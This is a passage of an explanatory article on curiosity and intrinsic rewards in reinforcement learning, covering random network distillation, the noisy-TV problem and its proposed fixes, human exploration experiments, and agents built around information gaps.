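The target's output means nothing, but the predictor gets better at reproducing it for observations like those it has trained on. A large error therefore suggests that the agent has rarely seen anything similar. One experiment tested this by training a predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit the predictor trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit.

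A prediction can fail because the predictor has too little data, the outcome is random, the predictor lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training hasn't found the best solution. Only the lack of data is a good reason to explore. Random network distillation avoids errors caused by randomness, since its target always gives the same output for the same observation. It also avoids the capacity problem if the predictor is a suitable kind of network. The robot's random screen from the earlier example shows only black or white, so the predictor would soon learn both images and the reward would fade, whereas a forward model would keep making errors about which colour came next. However, the agent learns nothing from this predictor about the consequences of its actions, and can't use it to plan.

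In principle, training might produce a predictor that matches the target on every observation, including ones the agent has never seen, and the reward would then vanish too early. The digits experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalize that far.

The researchers also changed how the agent adds up its rewards. Usually the sum stops when the game ends. That makes an agent too cautious about exploring, because if a risky jump towards a secret room fails, it could lose all its future curiosity rewards. They therefore let the sum of curiosity rewards continue into the next game. They didn't do the same for the game's points, because an agent could then pick up an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever.

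The main test was the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Even a random agent leaves the first room once every few million steps, and good learning algorithms could score about 2,500 points without a special exploration method. But the best exploration methods that used neither human demonstrations nor access to the game's internal state had found only about half of the first level's 24 rooms. This table gives the average final scores in six games with sparse rewards. The agent without curiosity used PPO, the learning algorithm the distillation agent was built on.

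| Game | Distillation | No curiosity | Forward-model error | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
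| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

Distillation clearly helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Venture* and *Private Eye*. It made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and no agent scored any points in *Pitfall!*. The forward-model agent did badly in *Montezuma's Revenge* because of the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent stays with a source of randomness because its prediction error there never falls.

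Agents trained on the distillation reward alone, without points, still found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. With both rewards, the best run visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level once and scored 17,500. The agents needed a lot of practice, about two billion frames in most experiments. Results varied widely between runs, which Burda and colleagues attribute to early choices such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room.

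They also found that curiosity about the next few moments was enough to make the agent try an object or avoid one, but not to carry out a long plan. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. Opening an easy door earns points immediately, while saving a key brings no surprise until much later. The agent solved this only rarely and by luck.

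### What came after

Later methods have surpassed these scores. In 2019, Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues reported an average score above 43,000 in *Montezuma's Revenge* with Go-Explore, a method that records promising states, returns to one of them and explores from there. In 2020, DeepMind presented Agent57, which beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the usual Atari set, including *Pitfall!*. Agent57 still used random network distillation, combined with a reward for reaching states that are new within the current game.

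Researchers still use the older methods as components. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) used a distillation agent for its experiments in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a robot system that computes curiosity from the errors of its vision and world models. *Subjective functions* (2025) reviews designs that reward errors in the agent's estimate of its own future reward instead of errors in predicting the next observation. All these methods are difficult to compare because results with intrinsic rewards depend heavily on implementation details, as *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) notes.

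### Finding things without a question

A surprise-driven agent can discover things that nobody thought to ask about. The distillation agent's intrinsic reward jumped when it first picked up a torch in *Montezuma's Revenge*, after passing through 17 rooms, even though it had not been given a question about torches or a list of objects the game might contain.

By contrast, the robot's information gap about the closed box covers only the four objects it is considering. It doesn't cover a fifth object, or a tune that plays when the robot opens the box. A robot rewarded for prediction error would receive a large reward for either, as long as its predictor takes in the relevant sights and sounds. This makes prediction error more useful when the agent knows too little about its environment to form good questions.

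But the agent has to come across a surprise before it can be drawn back to it, and it usually needs a series of smaller surprises to get there. There were none at Mario's pit, where every failed jump ended in the same familiar way and nothing in the agent's experience indicated that the level continued on the other side. An agent with an explicit question about what lay beyond the pit would have had a reason to keep trying, though it would still have had to find the right key presses.

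## What goes wrong when the world is random, and which repairs work?

The *Super Mario Bros.* agent stopped at the pit because it had run out of surprises. An agent can also get stuck in front of something that keeps surprising it, such as the robot's random black-or-white screen. This is called the noisy-TV problem. If black is 0 and white is 1, the guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 whichever colour appears. The squared error is 0.25 at every step, so after 100 steps the robot has earned an intrinsic reward of 25 without learning anything.

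The screen can also keep the robot away from things it could learn. If the reward is surprisal, each new colour gives 1 bit, and opening the box gives 2 bits, but only once. Suppose the box is at the end of a bare corridor, so the robot must walk three steps without reward and open it on the fourth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, while four more steps at the screen are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.44. After opening the box, the robot could do no better than walk back to the screen, so it never leaves.

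Burda and colleagues point out that even an agent with a perfect model expects a reward equal to the entropy of the next outcome, so it seeks out the most random outcomes it can find. A screen that follows a complicated rule, with no true randomness, will attract the agent just as strongly if the agent's model is too simple to learn the rule.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed the problem in the games of their large study, so they built a test for it. They added a television to their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The television slowed learning drastically, though after long training some agents still learned to reach the goal every time.

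This happened with random features and with features from an inverse model, which are supposed to leave out whatever doesn't concern the agent. The inverse-model features probably kept the picture because the agent held the remote control. An inverse model has to work out which action the agent took, and a sudden change of picture is strong evidence that the agent pressed the button. The leaves in Pathak and colleagues' example move whatever the agent does, so an inverse model can ignore them.

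Random network distillation copes with the robot's screen because the screen has only two pictures. A screen that showed a new random picture at every step would stay unfamiliar for far longer. Any reward for novelty has this weakness, since randomness can produce a great many things the agent has never seen.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's own answer was to reward learning progress, which can be written as

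intrinsic reward = log₂ p_after(x) − log₂ p_before(x),

where x is what the agent has just observed, p_before is the probability the model gave to x beforehand, and p_after is the probability it would give to x after learning from it. The robot gives each colour a probability of 1/2 before and after, so the screen earns nothing. When it opens the box, the probability of the object inside rises from 1/4 to 1, and the robot earns 2 bits.

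Robots usually estimate progress more crudely, by comparing recent errors with earlier ones. In *Motivated Cognition*, Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2017) describe an experiment that put a four-legged robot on an infant's play mat with some objects and a second, "adult" robot. One part of its program learned to predict the results of its movements. Another grouped situations and movements into regions, tracked how the prediction errors changed in each region, and split a region when some parts of it proved easier to learn than others. The robot then chose a region with a probability proportional to its recent progress there.

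Suppose it has four activities to choose from, with these invented errors:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Progress | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| Watching the random screen | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Pushing a ball | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Calling to the other robot | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 20% |

The robot will mostly push the ball until its predictions stop improving, and then turn to the other robot. In practice, it must keep some chance of choosing each activity, because progress may begin later in one that currently shows none. Without a curriculum, the robot in the play-mat experiment moved in stages through increasingly complex activities and discovered simple vocal exchanges with its companion. Gottlieb and colleagues report that a robot with this design learned hand-eye coordination much faster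 than robots that explored at random or sought the greatest uncertainty.

The weak point is measuring progress. If a screen shows white 10% of the time, the best guess is 0.1, which has a squared error of 0.81 when white appears and 0.01 when it doesn't. The average error is 0.17 over ten steps with two whites and 0.01 over ten steps with none. A robot that saw the first run and then the second would mistake this chance drop in error for a lot of progress.

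Learning-progress monitoring, the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced in 2025, addresses this with a second network. The extra network learns what error to expect from the previous version of the predictor in a given situation, and the reward is in essence

intrinsic reward = expected error of the previous version − actual error of the current version.

On the mostly black screen, the expected error is 0.09. The robot earns 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08 nine times out of ten and 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.72 the rest of the time, so its average reward is exactly zero. The individual rewards still vary, so the policy needs enough experience to average them. Where the second network overestimates the old error, the agent earns a reward for progress it hasn't made.

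### Rewarding a change of mind

Another approach is to look at what the agent believes about its environment instead of at its predictions. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works. The agent has a probability for each possible θ, and the reward is the distance that an observation moves these probabilities:

intrinsic reward = Σ p_after(θ) log₂ [p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)].

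This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single observation, it is never negative and can differ from the fall in entropy, but the two are equal on average, so it rewards information gain. The agent again earns 2 bits from the box and nothing from the screen. This reward also fades once the agent knows how its environment works.

The difficulty is that a neural network has no built-in list of possible worlds and their probabilities. VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a network in which each weight is a bell curve instead of a single number. The curves represent the agent's beliefs, and the reward is how far they shift when the network learns from a new observation. They only roughly approximate what an agent believes about an environment such as a maze.

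It also takes a lot of computation. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) discusses a similar method by Kawahara and colleagues that measures the shift once per training update. If the update uses a batch of observations, they all share one curiosity value, so the agent can't tell which ones it learned from. Identifying them requires a separate calculation for each observation.

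Disagreement among several models is a cheaper substitute, which Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed in 2019. The agent trains a group of N predictors that start from different random values, and its reward is the spread of their predictions:

intrinsic reward = (1/N) Σ ‖f_i(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²,

where f_i is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average prediction. Five models that have seen little of the screen might predict 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.068. After enough practice, they all predict 0.5 and the reward is zero, although every one of them is still wrong about the next colour. The agent can calculate this reward before it acts, because the formula doesn't include the outcome. However, models of the same design may make the same mistake. If they agree on a wrong prediction in a place where the agent has little data, it has no reason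 to go there and find out.

Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2023), kept prediction error but removed the part that nobody could have predicted. After each step, a network looks back at the outcome and produces a summary, z, of whatever the earlier situation and action did not determine. The predictor then gets z as an extra input:

intrinsic reward = ‖f(x(t), a(t), z(t+1)) − x(t+1)‖².

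For the random screen, z is in effect "it came up white". Given z, the predictor gets the picture right and the reward disappears. But z could also contain the whole answer every time, which would remove the reward for things the agent could have learned to predict. Training therefore penalizes any z that is related to the earlier situation and action. The method works only as well as this penalty keeps z independent of them, and early in training the agent can't yet tell what is random from what it hasn't learned.

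### Walls that change colour

Tinker and colleagues wanted a measure that assigned a separate value to every observation at little cost. Their agent has a world model with a memory, which produces a short hidden description, z, of the present situation. At each step, the model first gives a probability distribution p(z) from its memory and the last action. Then it looks at the new observation and gives a revised distribution q(z). Hidden-state curiosity is the divergence between the two,

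intrinsic reward = D[q(z) ‖ p(z)],

limited to a range from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested it on a simulated robot duck in mazes. The duck saw an 8 by 8 image showing the colour and distance of each point, and had 30 steps to leave the maze. In the first maze, the exit on the left was close and gave a reward of 1. The exit on the right was farther away, behind an obstacle, and gave 0 or 10 with equal probability, so it was worth 5 on average. In a second series of three mazes, the correct exit changed sides each time the maze grew, so the agents had to give up a habit that had just been rewarded. The researchers trained 360 agents of each of six types. Each type had an intrinsic reward for curiosity, one for varied actions, both, or neither. They repeated the experiments with walls near wrong exits changing to random colours at every step.

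With ordinary walls, agents with both kinds of intrinsic reward found the correct exit most often, whichever form of curiosity they had. The changing walls made agents with prediction-error curiosity significantly worse in the first maze, and some travelled in circles and kept looking at the colours. The same walls did not detectably harm agents with hidden-state curiosity.

Tinker and colleagues explain that a model which expects random colours needn't revise its description when it sees one, but this holds only if the description leaves out the particular colour. If z recorded that the wall had just turned green, q(z) would differ from p(z) at every step and the agent would earn a reward for watching the noise. A training penalty on every difference between the two distributions prevents this, and the designer chooses its weight. The model may record the noise if the weight is too small,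 or ignore things that matter if it is too large. The researchers found their settings through extensive trial and error, and they leave the effect of these settings on the response to noise for future work. They haven't yet tried the method on a physical robot. They also placed the changing walls only near wrong exits, where an agent attracted to noise was bound to lose some reward.

### Splitting surprise into its parts

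A learning-progress reward is slow to compute because the model has to learn from every observation before its improvement can be measured. Large sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, can adapt much faster through in-context learning, which means they use a series of examples in their input to improve their next prediction without changing their weights. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) ask whether this could supply a reward for information gain. They train a sequence model on data from many environments, freeze it, and then train a policy on rewards calculated from the model's predictions.

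First they split surprisal into the reducible and irreducible parts described earlier. If the model predicts as well as its data allow, then on average

surprisal = information gain + remaining randomness.

As the agent learns, the first term shrinks and the second doesn't. An agent that maximizes surprisal therefore ends up maximizing the randomness.

The sum is easy to check for a bent coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both cases equally likely at the start. The first toss has a surprisal of 1 bit. Someone who knew which way the coin was bent would still face 0.47 bits of randomness, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. Two other rewards from the paper come out close to that figure without matching it:

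| Reward for the first toss | Average in bits |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | 1.00 |
| Learning progress | 0.71 |
| Information gain | 0.53 |
| Help in predicting the next two tosses | 0.41 |
| Help in predicting the next toss | 0.32 |

Learning progress is too high because it measures the model's improvement on the same toss the model has just learned from. After one head, the model raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.82, so learning progress is log₂(0.82 / 0.5), or 0.71. The last two rows show a reward that Elmoznino and colleagues propose, which measures how much worse the sequence model predicts all later observations when one observation is hidden from it. This reward is too low because later tosses partly reveal what the hidden one would have shown, but it approaches the information gain of 0.53 as the number of later tosses grows. Information gain therefore lies between two rewards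 that researchers can calculate.

All of this assumes that each result depends on the agent's action and the unknown facts, but not on the previous result. The assumption holds for coin tosses and many scientific experiments, but not for moving through a maze. A robot may know exactly how slippery a floor is and still not know where its next step will take it. If it slides to the left, observing its new position helps it predict the next observation but teaches it nothing about the floor. The proposed reward still includes this improvement in prediction. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in environments of this general kind, no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in every case.

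They tested the rewards in three settings that do meet the assumption. In one, the agent had to learn an unknown function by measuring it at points on a checkerboard where some squares gave much noisier readings than others. An agent trained on surprisal measured the noisy squares. As training went on, its reward rose while its knowledge of the function got worse, until it did significantly worse than an agent that chose points at random. Agents trained on the other two rewards did about as well as one trained directly on the accuracy of what it learned.

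The second setting was the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, and the third was a game of discovering what potions do to stones. Without noise, surprisal worked very well in both, as the formula implies, because the remaining randomness is zero. The researchers then added noise by having each *Mastermind* game replace one particular colour with a random one before scoring the guess, and they did something similar with one type of stone. Surprisal now did worse than random choices in both games, while the other two rewards kept working.

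The results are clear, but the conditions were favourable. The noisy squares were in the same place in every episode, so the policy could learn where not to look. The sequence model was also trained on data from random actions, and Elmoznino and colleagues warn that its predictions may get worse on the different data a curious policy collects. Their rewards also cannot be given until the end of an episode, which is a problem for an agent that has only one episode.

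### Which reward explores best?

Most tests of these repairs add a source of noise to an environment and show that rewarding surprise works badly there. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) instead compares six intrinsic rewards across many generated environments. A typical environment had 100 states, with four rooms of 16 states joined by corridors. Some environments contained a room that was easy to fall into and hard to leave, much as dying in a video game returns the player to the start. Others had a room with exits to everywhere, or a room where actions often led to a random neighbouring state.

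The experiments measured how fast agents discovered every state, how accurately they learned where each action leads, and how evenly they spread their visits across states. Agents that sought information gain were best on average at discovery and accuracy, and agents that sought surprise came close in many environments. Agents that sought novelty, meaning rarely visited states, spread their visits most evenly.

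Randomness hurt the surprise-seekers less than the maze with the television might suggest. While the agents were still learning, surprise and information gain were strongly correlated (0.87 or more), because an untried action scores high on both. But once the surprise-seekers had learned enough about the environment, they spent much of their time in the random room, so their visits were no longer even. Agents that sought information gain had no reward left by then and drifted towards random behaviour. An agent in a small environment can therefore finish most of its exploring before the noise distracts it, but in a large environment it may encounter the noise when it has explored very little.

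The layout mattered as much as the randomness. In a long corridor where many actions led back to one small room, novelty was among the best rewards for discovery. In a branching tree, it was one of the worst, because novelty-seeking agents sometimes chose an action already known to lead somewhere unusual over one they had never tried, and so missed whole branches. Information gain was weak in the corridor instead, because agents that tried to take every action kept ending up in the small room, which was hard to leave.

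Gruaz and colleagues found that agents driven by a mixture of novelty and information gain were almost always close to the best on every measure across 135 classes of environment. These agents also did well when the researchers hid an extrinsic reward, either from the start or after 2,000 steps. All the agents tested had perfect memories, planned with an explicit model of every state, and could compute information gain exactly. Agents that learn from images can do none of this, and the study leaves open how such limits would change the ranking.

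### People and random outcomes

People seem to be drawn to randomness too. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 63 participants search a network of 61 images for a prize, and analysed the results of 57. Each image had three buttons that led to other images. A path of six images led to a prize, and wrong turns led to two dead-end images from which participants had to start again. At the fourth image on the path, one button led at random to one of 50 further images, none of which held a prize. From each of these, one button led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

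Participants knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a prize five times. The researchers made two of the prizes so improbable that, in practice, each participant found the same prize every time, though its value varied from person to person. Participants who had found the 4-franc prize had nothing more to gain by exploring, while those who had found the 2-franc prize knew that there were better ones.

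Participants who found 2 francs spent the most time among the random images. Their searches were as long in the fifth round as in the second, and the data were 3.7 times more probable if search length was unrelated to the round than if it was related. Some of those who had found 4 francs also kept returning to the random images. Being lost doesn't fully explain this, because when participants drew a map afterwards, at least 75% of them got each link right on the path from the dead ends to the sixth image, and 30 of the 57 drew that whole path correctly.

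Modirshanechi and colleagues found that a model driven by novelty explained people's choices better than models driven by surprise or information gain. An agent that seeks information gain would have lost interest as it learned how the random images were connected, but with 50 of them, there was nearly always one that a participant had seldom seen. This result may not generalize, because simulations by Gruaz and colleagues favour novelty in exactly this kind of layout, a single path with many ways to fall back. Gruaz and colleagues suggest repeating an earlier experiment of the same type in a branching environment, where a preference for novelty would serve people badly.

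Loewenstein's theory suggests another interpretation, that the people who had found 2 francs kept exploring because they still had a definite question about where the better prizes were. Nothing they saw among the random images answered it, so the information gap stayed open however well they knew the layout. The people who had found 4 francs had no such question about money, and they did explore less. But they also had less to gain, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an open question from the hope of a bigger prize. The question about money also doesn't explain why some of the people who had found 4 francs kept exploring.

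## Has anyone built an agent driven by an information gap?

The participants who had found 2 francs may have had a definite question, but an agent that seeks surprise or novelty has none. Several groups have tried to give an agent something closer to one, and they have implemented the "gap" in quite different ways.

### Gaps as loops in a network

Patankar, Ouellet and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsically Motivated Graph Exploration Using Network Theories of Human Curiosity*, treat knowledge as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. On Wikipedia, for example, the nodes would be articles. The agent starts at one node and moves to a new one at each step, usually a neighbour of the last. It knows the nodes it has visited and every link between them. A gap is a loop of links with a hole in the middle.

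The number of such holes is called the first Betti number, β₁, and comes from topology, the mathematics of shapes. Three nodes that all link to each other form a triangle, which counts as filled in and so has no hole. Four nodes linked in a square have one hole. For simple connected graphs like the ones in this example,

β₁ = links − nodes + 1 − triangles.

Suppose the agent has visited A, B, C and D, which form a square, so β₁ is 4 − 4 + 1 − 0 = 1. It is now at D and can choose among three neighbours:

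| Next node | Linked to | Links | Nodes | Triangles | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | A, B, C and D | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| F | D | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| G | B and D | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Node E closes the gap by connecting four other nodes. But the reward at each step is β₁, so the agent receives 0 for visiting E and 2 for visiting G, which opens a second gap. An open gap also adds to the reward at every later step until it is closed. The agent therefore gets more reward by opening gaps and leaving them open than by closing them. This is almost the reverse of Loewenstein's theory, in which an open gap is unpleasant and finding the answer brings relief.

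Patankar and colleagues justify the reward with their earlier finding that loops accumulate as people browse Wikipedia. But in that work, they also found that people's paths contain fewer gaps than suitable statistical baselines. The loops may accumulate simply because the visited network keeps growing, even as people limit how many form.

The researchers trained agents on four kinds of artificial network with 50 nodes each. In every run, the agent visited ten nodes. It used a graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, to estimate how much reward each possible next node would bring in the long run. The main comparison was with a greedy agent that calculated β₁ for every possible next node and took the highest. These are the average total rewards:

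| Kind of network | Random agent | Greedy agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between nearby nodes | 0.31 | 1.50 | 2.31 |
| Mostly local links, some long ones | 1.14 | 2.71 | 3.30 |
| A few hubs with many links | 7.59 | 19.33 | 21.97 |
| Links placed at random | 9.20 | 25.20 | 24.06 |

The trained agent beat the greedy agent in three of the four, so looking ahead usually helps to create gaps. The researchers also tested it on larger networks of the kind with links between nearby nodes, and it kept its lead in networks up to about a hundred times larger than those it had trained on.

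The agent doesn't learn any facts. Its reward depends only on the pattern of links and would be the same if every article were blank. The agent has no question or reference point, and it stops after a set number of steps, regardless of how many gaps are open.

The researchers also tested whether the trained agents could help predict what people choose next. They used the agents to adjust PageRank, an algorithm that ranks pages by how often someone following links at random would reach them. The gap reward, which counts loops, improved predictions by 4.2% for films and 5.4% for books. It helped least in Wikispeedia, a game in which people follow links to reach a given Wikipedia article, and the only one of the three cases where people were looking for something definite. The improvement there was 2.9%, with an equally large margin of error, while a rival reward based on how well the visited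 network can be compressed improved predictions by 12.2%.

Reversing the reward would not fix it. Suppose the agent earned 1 for each gap it closed and lost 1 for each gap it opened. It starts at a single node with no gaps, so without discounting, its final total would be minus the number of gaps still open. The best possible total is zero, which the agent could get by never opening a gap. Loewenstein faced the same puzzle about why readers of detective novels seek out unanswered questions.

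### The bookstore in the grid

Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, built an agent that does go looking. Specific curiosity is the desire for a particular piece of information, and they searched the research on people and animals for the properties a machine would need to have it. They settled on five:

1. Directedness: the learner acts to find out something it knows it doesn't know.
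2. Cessation when satisfied: its curiosity about a question ends when it gets the answer.
3. Voluntary exposure: it seeks out situations that make it curious.
4. Transience: its curiosity also ends if something distracts it.
5. Coherent long-term learning: it tends to become curious about things that connect with what it already knows.

The evidence for some of these is thin. Ady and colleagues found very little experimental work confirming that curiosity stops when satisfied. One exception is a study in which people who saw only a blurred picture reported more curiosity than people who then saw the clear version. For transience, they cite experiments by Golman and colleagues in which people who had failed to solve a puzzle were more willing to work for the solution if it was offered immediately than if it was offered a day later.

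Most intrinsic rewards come only after an observation, when it is no longer new, and they raise the value of the place where the agent made it, so the agent learns to go back. A reader who has found out who the murderer is has no reason to reread the page that revealed it, but may well return to the bookstore. Ady and colleagues argue that researchers often fail to separate the situation that makes a learner curious from the one that satisfies that curiosity.

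They grant that going back can be useful, because an agent needs several visits to estimate the average of a partly random outcome. But rewards that shrink with every visit have another weakness, because an agent can use up all the reward at the edge of an unexplored area and leave without entering it. The complaint that rewards arrive too late applies less to methods that can calculate a reward before acting, such as disagreement among several models. Ady and colleagues themselves point to a method by Shyam and colleagues (2019) that plans a route to events predicted to be novel.

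Their own agent lives on a grid of 11 by 11 squares, with a "bookstore" in the middle. It can move up, diagonally up or sideways, or stay where it is, and when it leaves the top of the grid, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row. Curiosity works as follows:

1. When the agent enters the bookstore, the program picks one of nine squares near the top at random. This is the target, where the agent will find its answer.
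2. The program gives every square a temporary value, which is lower the farther the square is from the target, because each step on the way costs 1.
3. The agent follows the rising values straight to the target.
4. When it arrives, the program deletes the target and resets the temporary values to zero.

When the agent isn't curious, it mostly moves to the neighbouring square with the highest lasting value, and moves at random one time in five. It learns these lasting values with the rule

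change in V(x) = 0.01 × [0.9 × V(x′) − V(x) − C(x)],

where x is the square it leaves, x′ the square it enters, V the lasting value and C the temporary one. Because C is negative, a square gains lasting value whenever the agent leaves it while curious, and gains more the farther away the answer still is.

Every target is four moves from the bookstore, so C at the bookstore is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73), or −3.44. If all lasting values start at zero, the first trip adds 0.034 to the bookstore's value and then 0.027, 0.019 and 0.010 to the values of the squares along the way. The target's value doesn't change, because the agent is no longer curious when it leaves. Later trips lead to different targets, so they raise the values of different squares, but every trip raises the bookstore's value.

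Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the agent learned to go straight from the bottom row to the bookstore, which gained the highest lasting value on the grid, while the targets' values stayed near zero. The agent therefore sought out new questions without favoring the places where it had answered earlier ones. A reward for reaching the target would probably not have produced this behavior.

However, this preference for the bookstore is the only one of the properties that the agent learned. Its program made it go to the target and stop there from the start. Ady and colleagues also say that they based their learning rule more on intuition than on theory. As a side effect, the rule also gives lasting value to squares that the agent merely crosses while curious. The researchers tried a grid 101 squares wide in which the agent reappeared at the bottom of the column it had left from, instead of in the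 middle. In one trial, it visited the bookstore only twice in 5,000 steps and spent most of its time wandering around an area it had once crossed on the way to a target, even though it had nothing to find out there.

The program also sets when the agent becomes curious and supplies the location of the answer and a perfect map. No extrinsic reward competes with the agent's curiosity. Although the researchers started from Loewenstein's theory, the target square contains no information. The agent has no set of possible answers with probabilities, so its gap has no size and is either open or closed.

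The program lacks the last two properties, transience and long-term learning. Without transience, an agent that stops only when satisfied may never stop pursuing an answer it can't reach. Even when every answer is within reach, each visit to the bookstore produces a new question. The agent therefore keeps becoming curious again for as long as the program runs, although each spell of curiosity ends.

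### A weight that falls as the gap closes

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, measure how far a gap is open and adjust the agent's curiosity to match. Their method decides which measurement to make next when measurements are expensive, as with laboratory tests. The designer first specifies the unknown quantity that matters, such as the position of a chemical leak. The method then picks the measurement with the highest score:

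score = β × expected information gain about the unknown − expected regret.

Regret is how far an outcome falls short of what the designer wants. The weight β determines how much regret the method will accept for one unit of information, and it changes after every measurement:

β = k × scale × (U − U*) / (U₀ − U*).

Here U is the current uncertainty about the unknown, U₀ is the starting uncertainty, and U* is the uncertainty at which the agent knows enough. The designer sets k. The scale is needed because information and regret have different units. To choose the scale, the method divides expected regret by expected information gain for each informative measurement available, and takes a value towards the upper end of these ratios. A measurement with an expected regret of 3 and an expected gain of 0.5 bits has a ratio of 6.

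If the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and the designer sets U* at 0.5 bits, the fraction in the formula falls to a half when 1.25 bits are left and to zero at 0.5 bits. U* serves as a reference point, though it isn't called one, so the method has the main parts of an information gap in Loewenstein's sense.

It departs from his theory in other ways. The fraction is largest at the start, when the agent knows least, so it doesn't produce the inverted U. In the experiments with a changing weight, the researchers set U* to zero, so only certainty would have closed the gap. They also kept β at 0.001 or above, so curiosity never completely disappeared, and each run ended when the agent had used up its measurements. The method also isn't reinforcement learning, since it scores one measurement at a time and doesn't train a policy.

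The first experiments simulated a drifting chemical plume. The agent could take eight sensor readings, choosing from 400 positions, to inform a decision. In the first task, it had to locate the source accurately enough to send a response team, but its initial beliefs favoured the wrong area. The second task was similar, except that mistakes near certain places were penalised more heavily. In the third, a repair crew could fix only two of six suspected leaks.

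Li and colleagues compared the falling weight with a constant weight of 5, with information gain alone, and with a greedy method based only on how much a reading would improve the decision. They also included information-directed sampling, an older method that balances expected loss against information using a ratio. The table gives the average expected loss remaining over the eight readings, so lower is better. Figures for the first two tasks are in thousandths, and the third has its own scale.

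| Method | Finding the source | Costly places | Choosing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling weight | 7.2 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Constant weight | 13.3 | 43.2 | 14.9 |
| Information gain alone | 13.3 | 43.2 | 24.5 |
| Greedy | 11.8 | 35.7 | 15.6 |
| Information-directed sampling | 12.0 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| Random readings | 24.5 | 52.2 | 35.0 |

The falling weight was clearly the best at finding the source. When some places were more costly, it did about as well as the greedy method, so curiosity added no measurable benefit there. In the task of choosing leaks, the constant weight had the lowest average, but with 20 runs per method the difference could easily be due to chance.

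The constant weight was a weak baseline in the first two tasks. It gave the same results as information gain alone, which suggests that with a weight of 5, information gain outweighed everything else. When the researchers tried five constant weights, the best was 0.1 for finding the source, 0 for the costly places and 5 for the leaks. A designer who had to pick one in advance would probably pick badly. That is a good argument for a weight that adjusts itself, but also partly for the scale in the formula, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the gap closing.

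The leak task also shows how an information gap can measure the wrong thing. The two real leaks were weak, and the agent initially gave each a probability of only 15%. The researchers defined U as the average uncertainty about the six suspects, counting each equally. At the start, each real leak contributed 0.61 bits to that average, while two unimportant suspects at 40% contributed 0.97 bits each, even though the loss from missing a real leak was more than thirty times as large. The average can therefore fall a lot while the important questions are still open, which may be why constant curiosity did well. U in this task lacks the attention weight in Golman and Loewenstein's formula, which increases with a question's importance.

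Another experiment tested the falling weight on a search for active drug molecules. The agent started with one known active molecule and could test 50 others out of about a thousand. The aim was to find active molecules in as many new chemical families as possible. With the falling weight, the agent found them in 9.75 new families on average, compared with 7.95 for information-directed sampling, 7.40 for information gain alone and 2.00 for the greedy method, which mostly stayed in the first molecule's family. Information-directed sampling found more active molecules in new families, about 21 against 15 for the falling weight, but they were more alike.

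### Robots that look until they know

Some robots start with a definite question because a person asks them one. In *Explore until Confident* (2024), a robot explores its surroundings to answer a question about them, such as whether someone has left the stove on. The robot builds a map of the scene and uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text as input, to help choose which parts to visit.

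The robot uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. An overconfident model makes the robot stop too soon, and an underconfident one makes it waste time. The designers correct for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses practice questions with known answers to work out how reliable a given level of confidence is.

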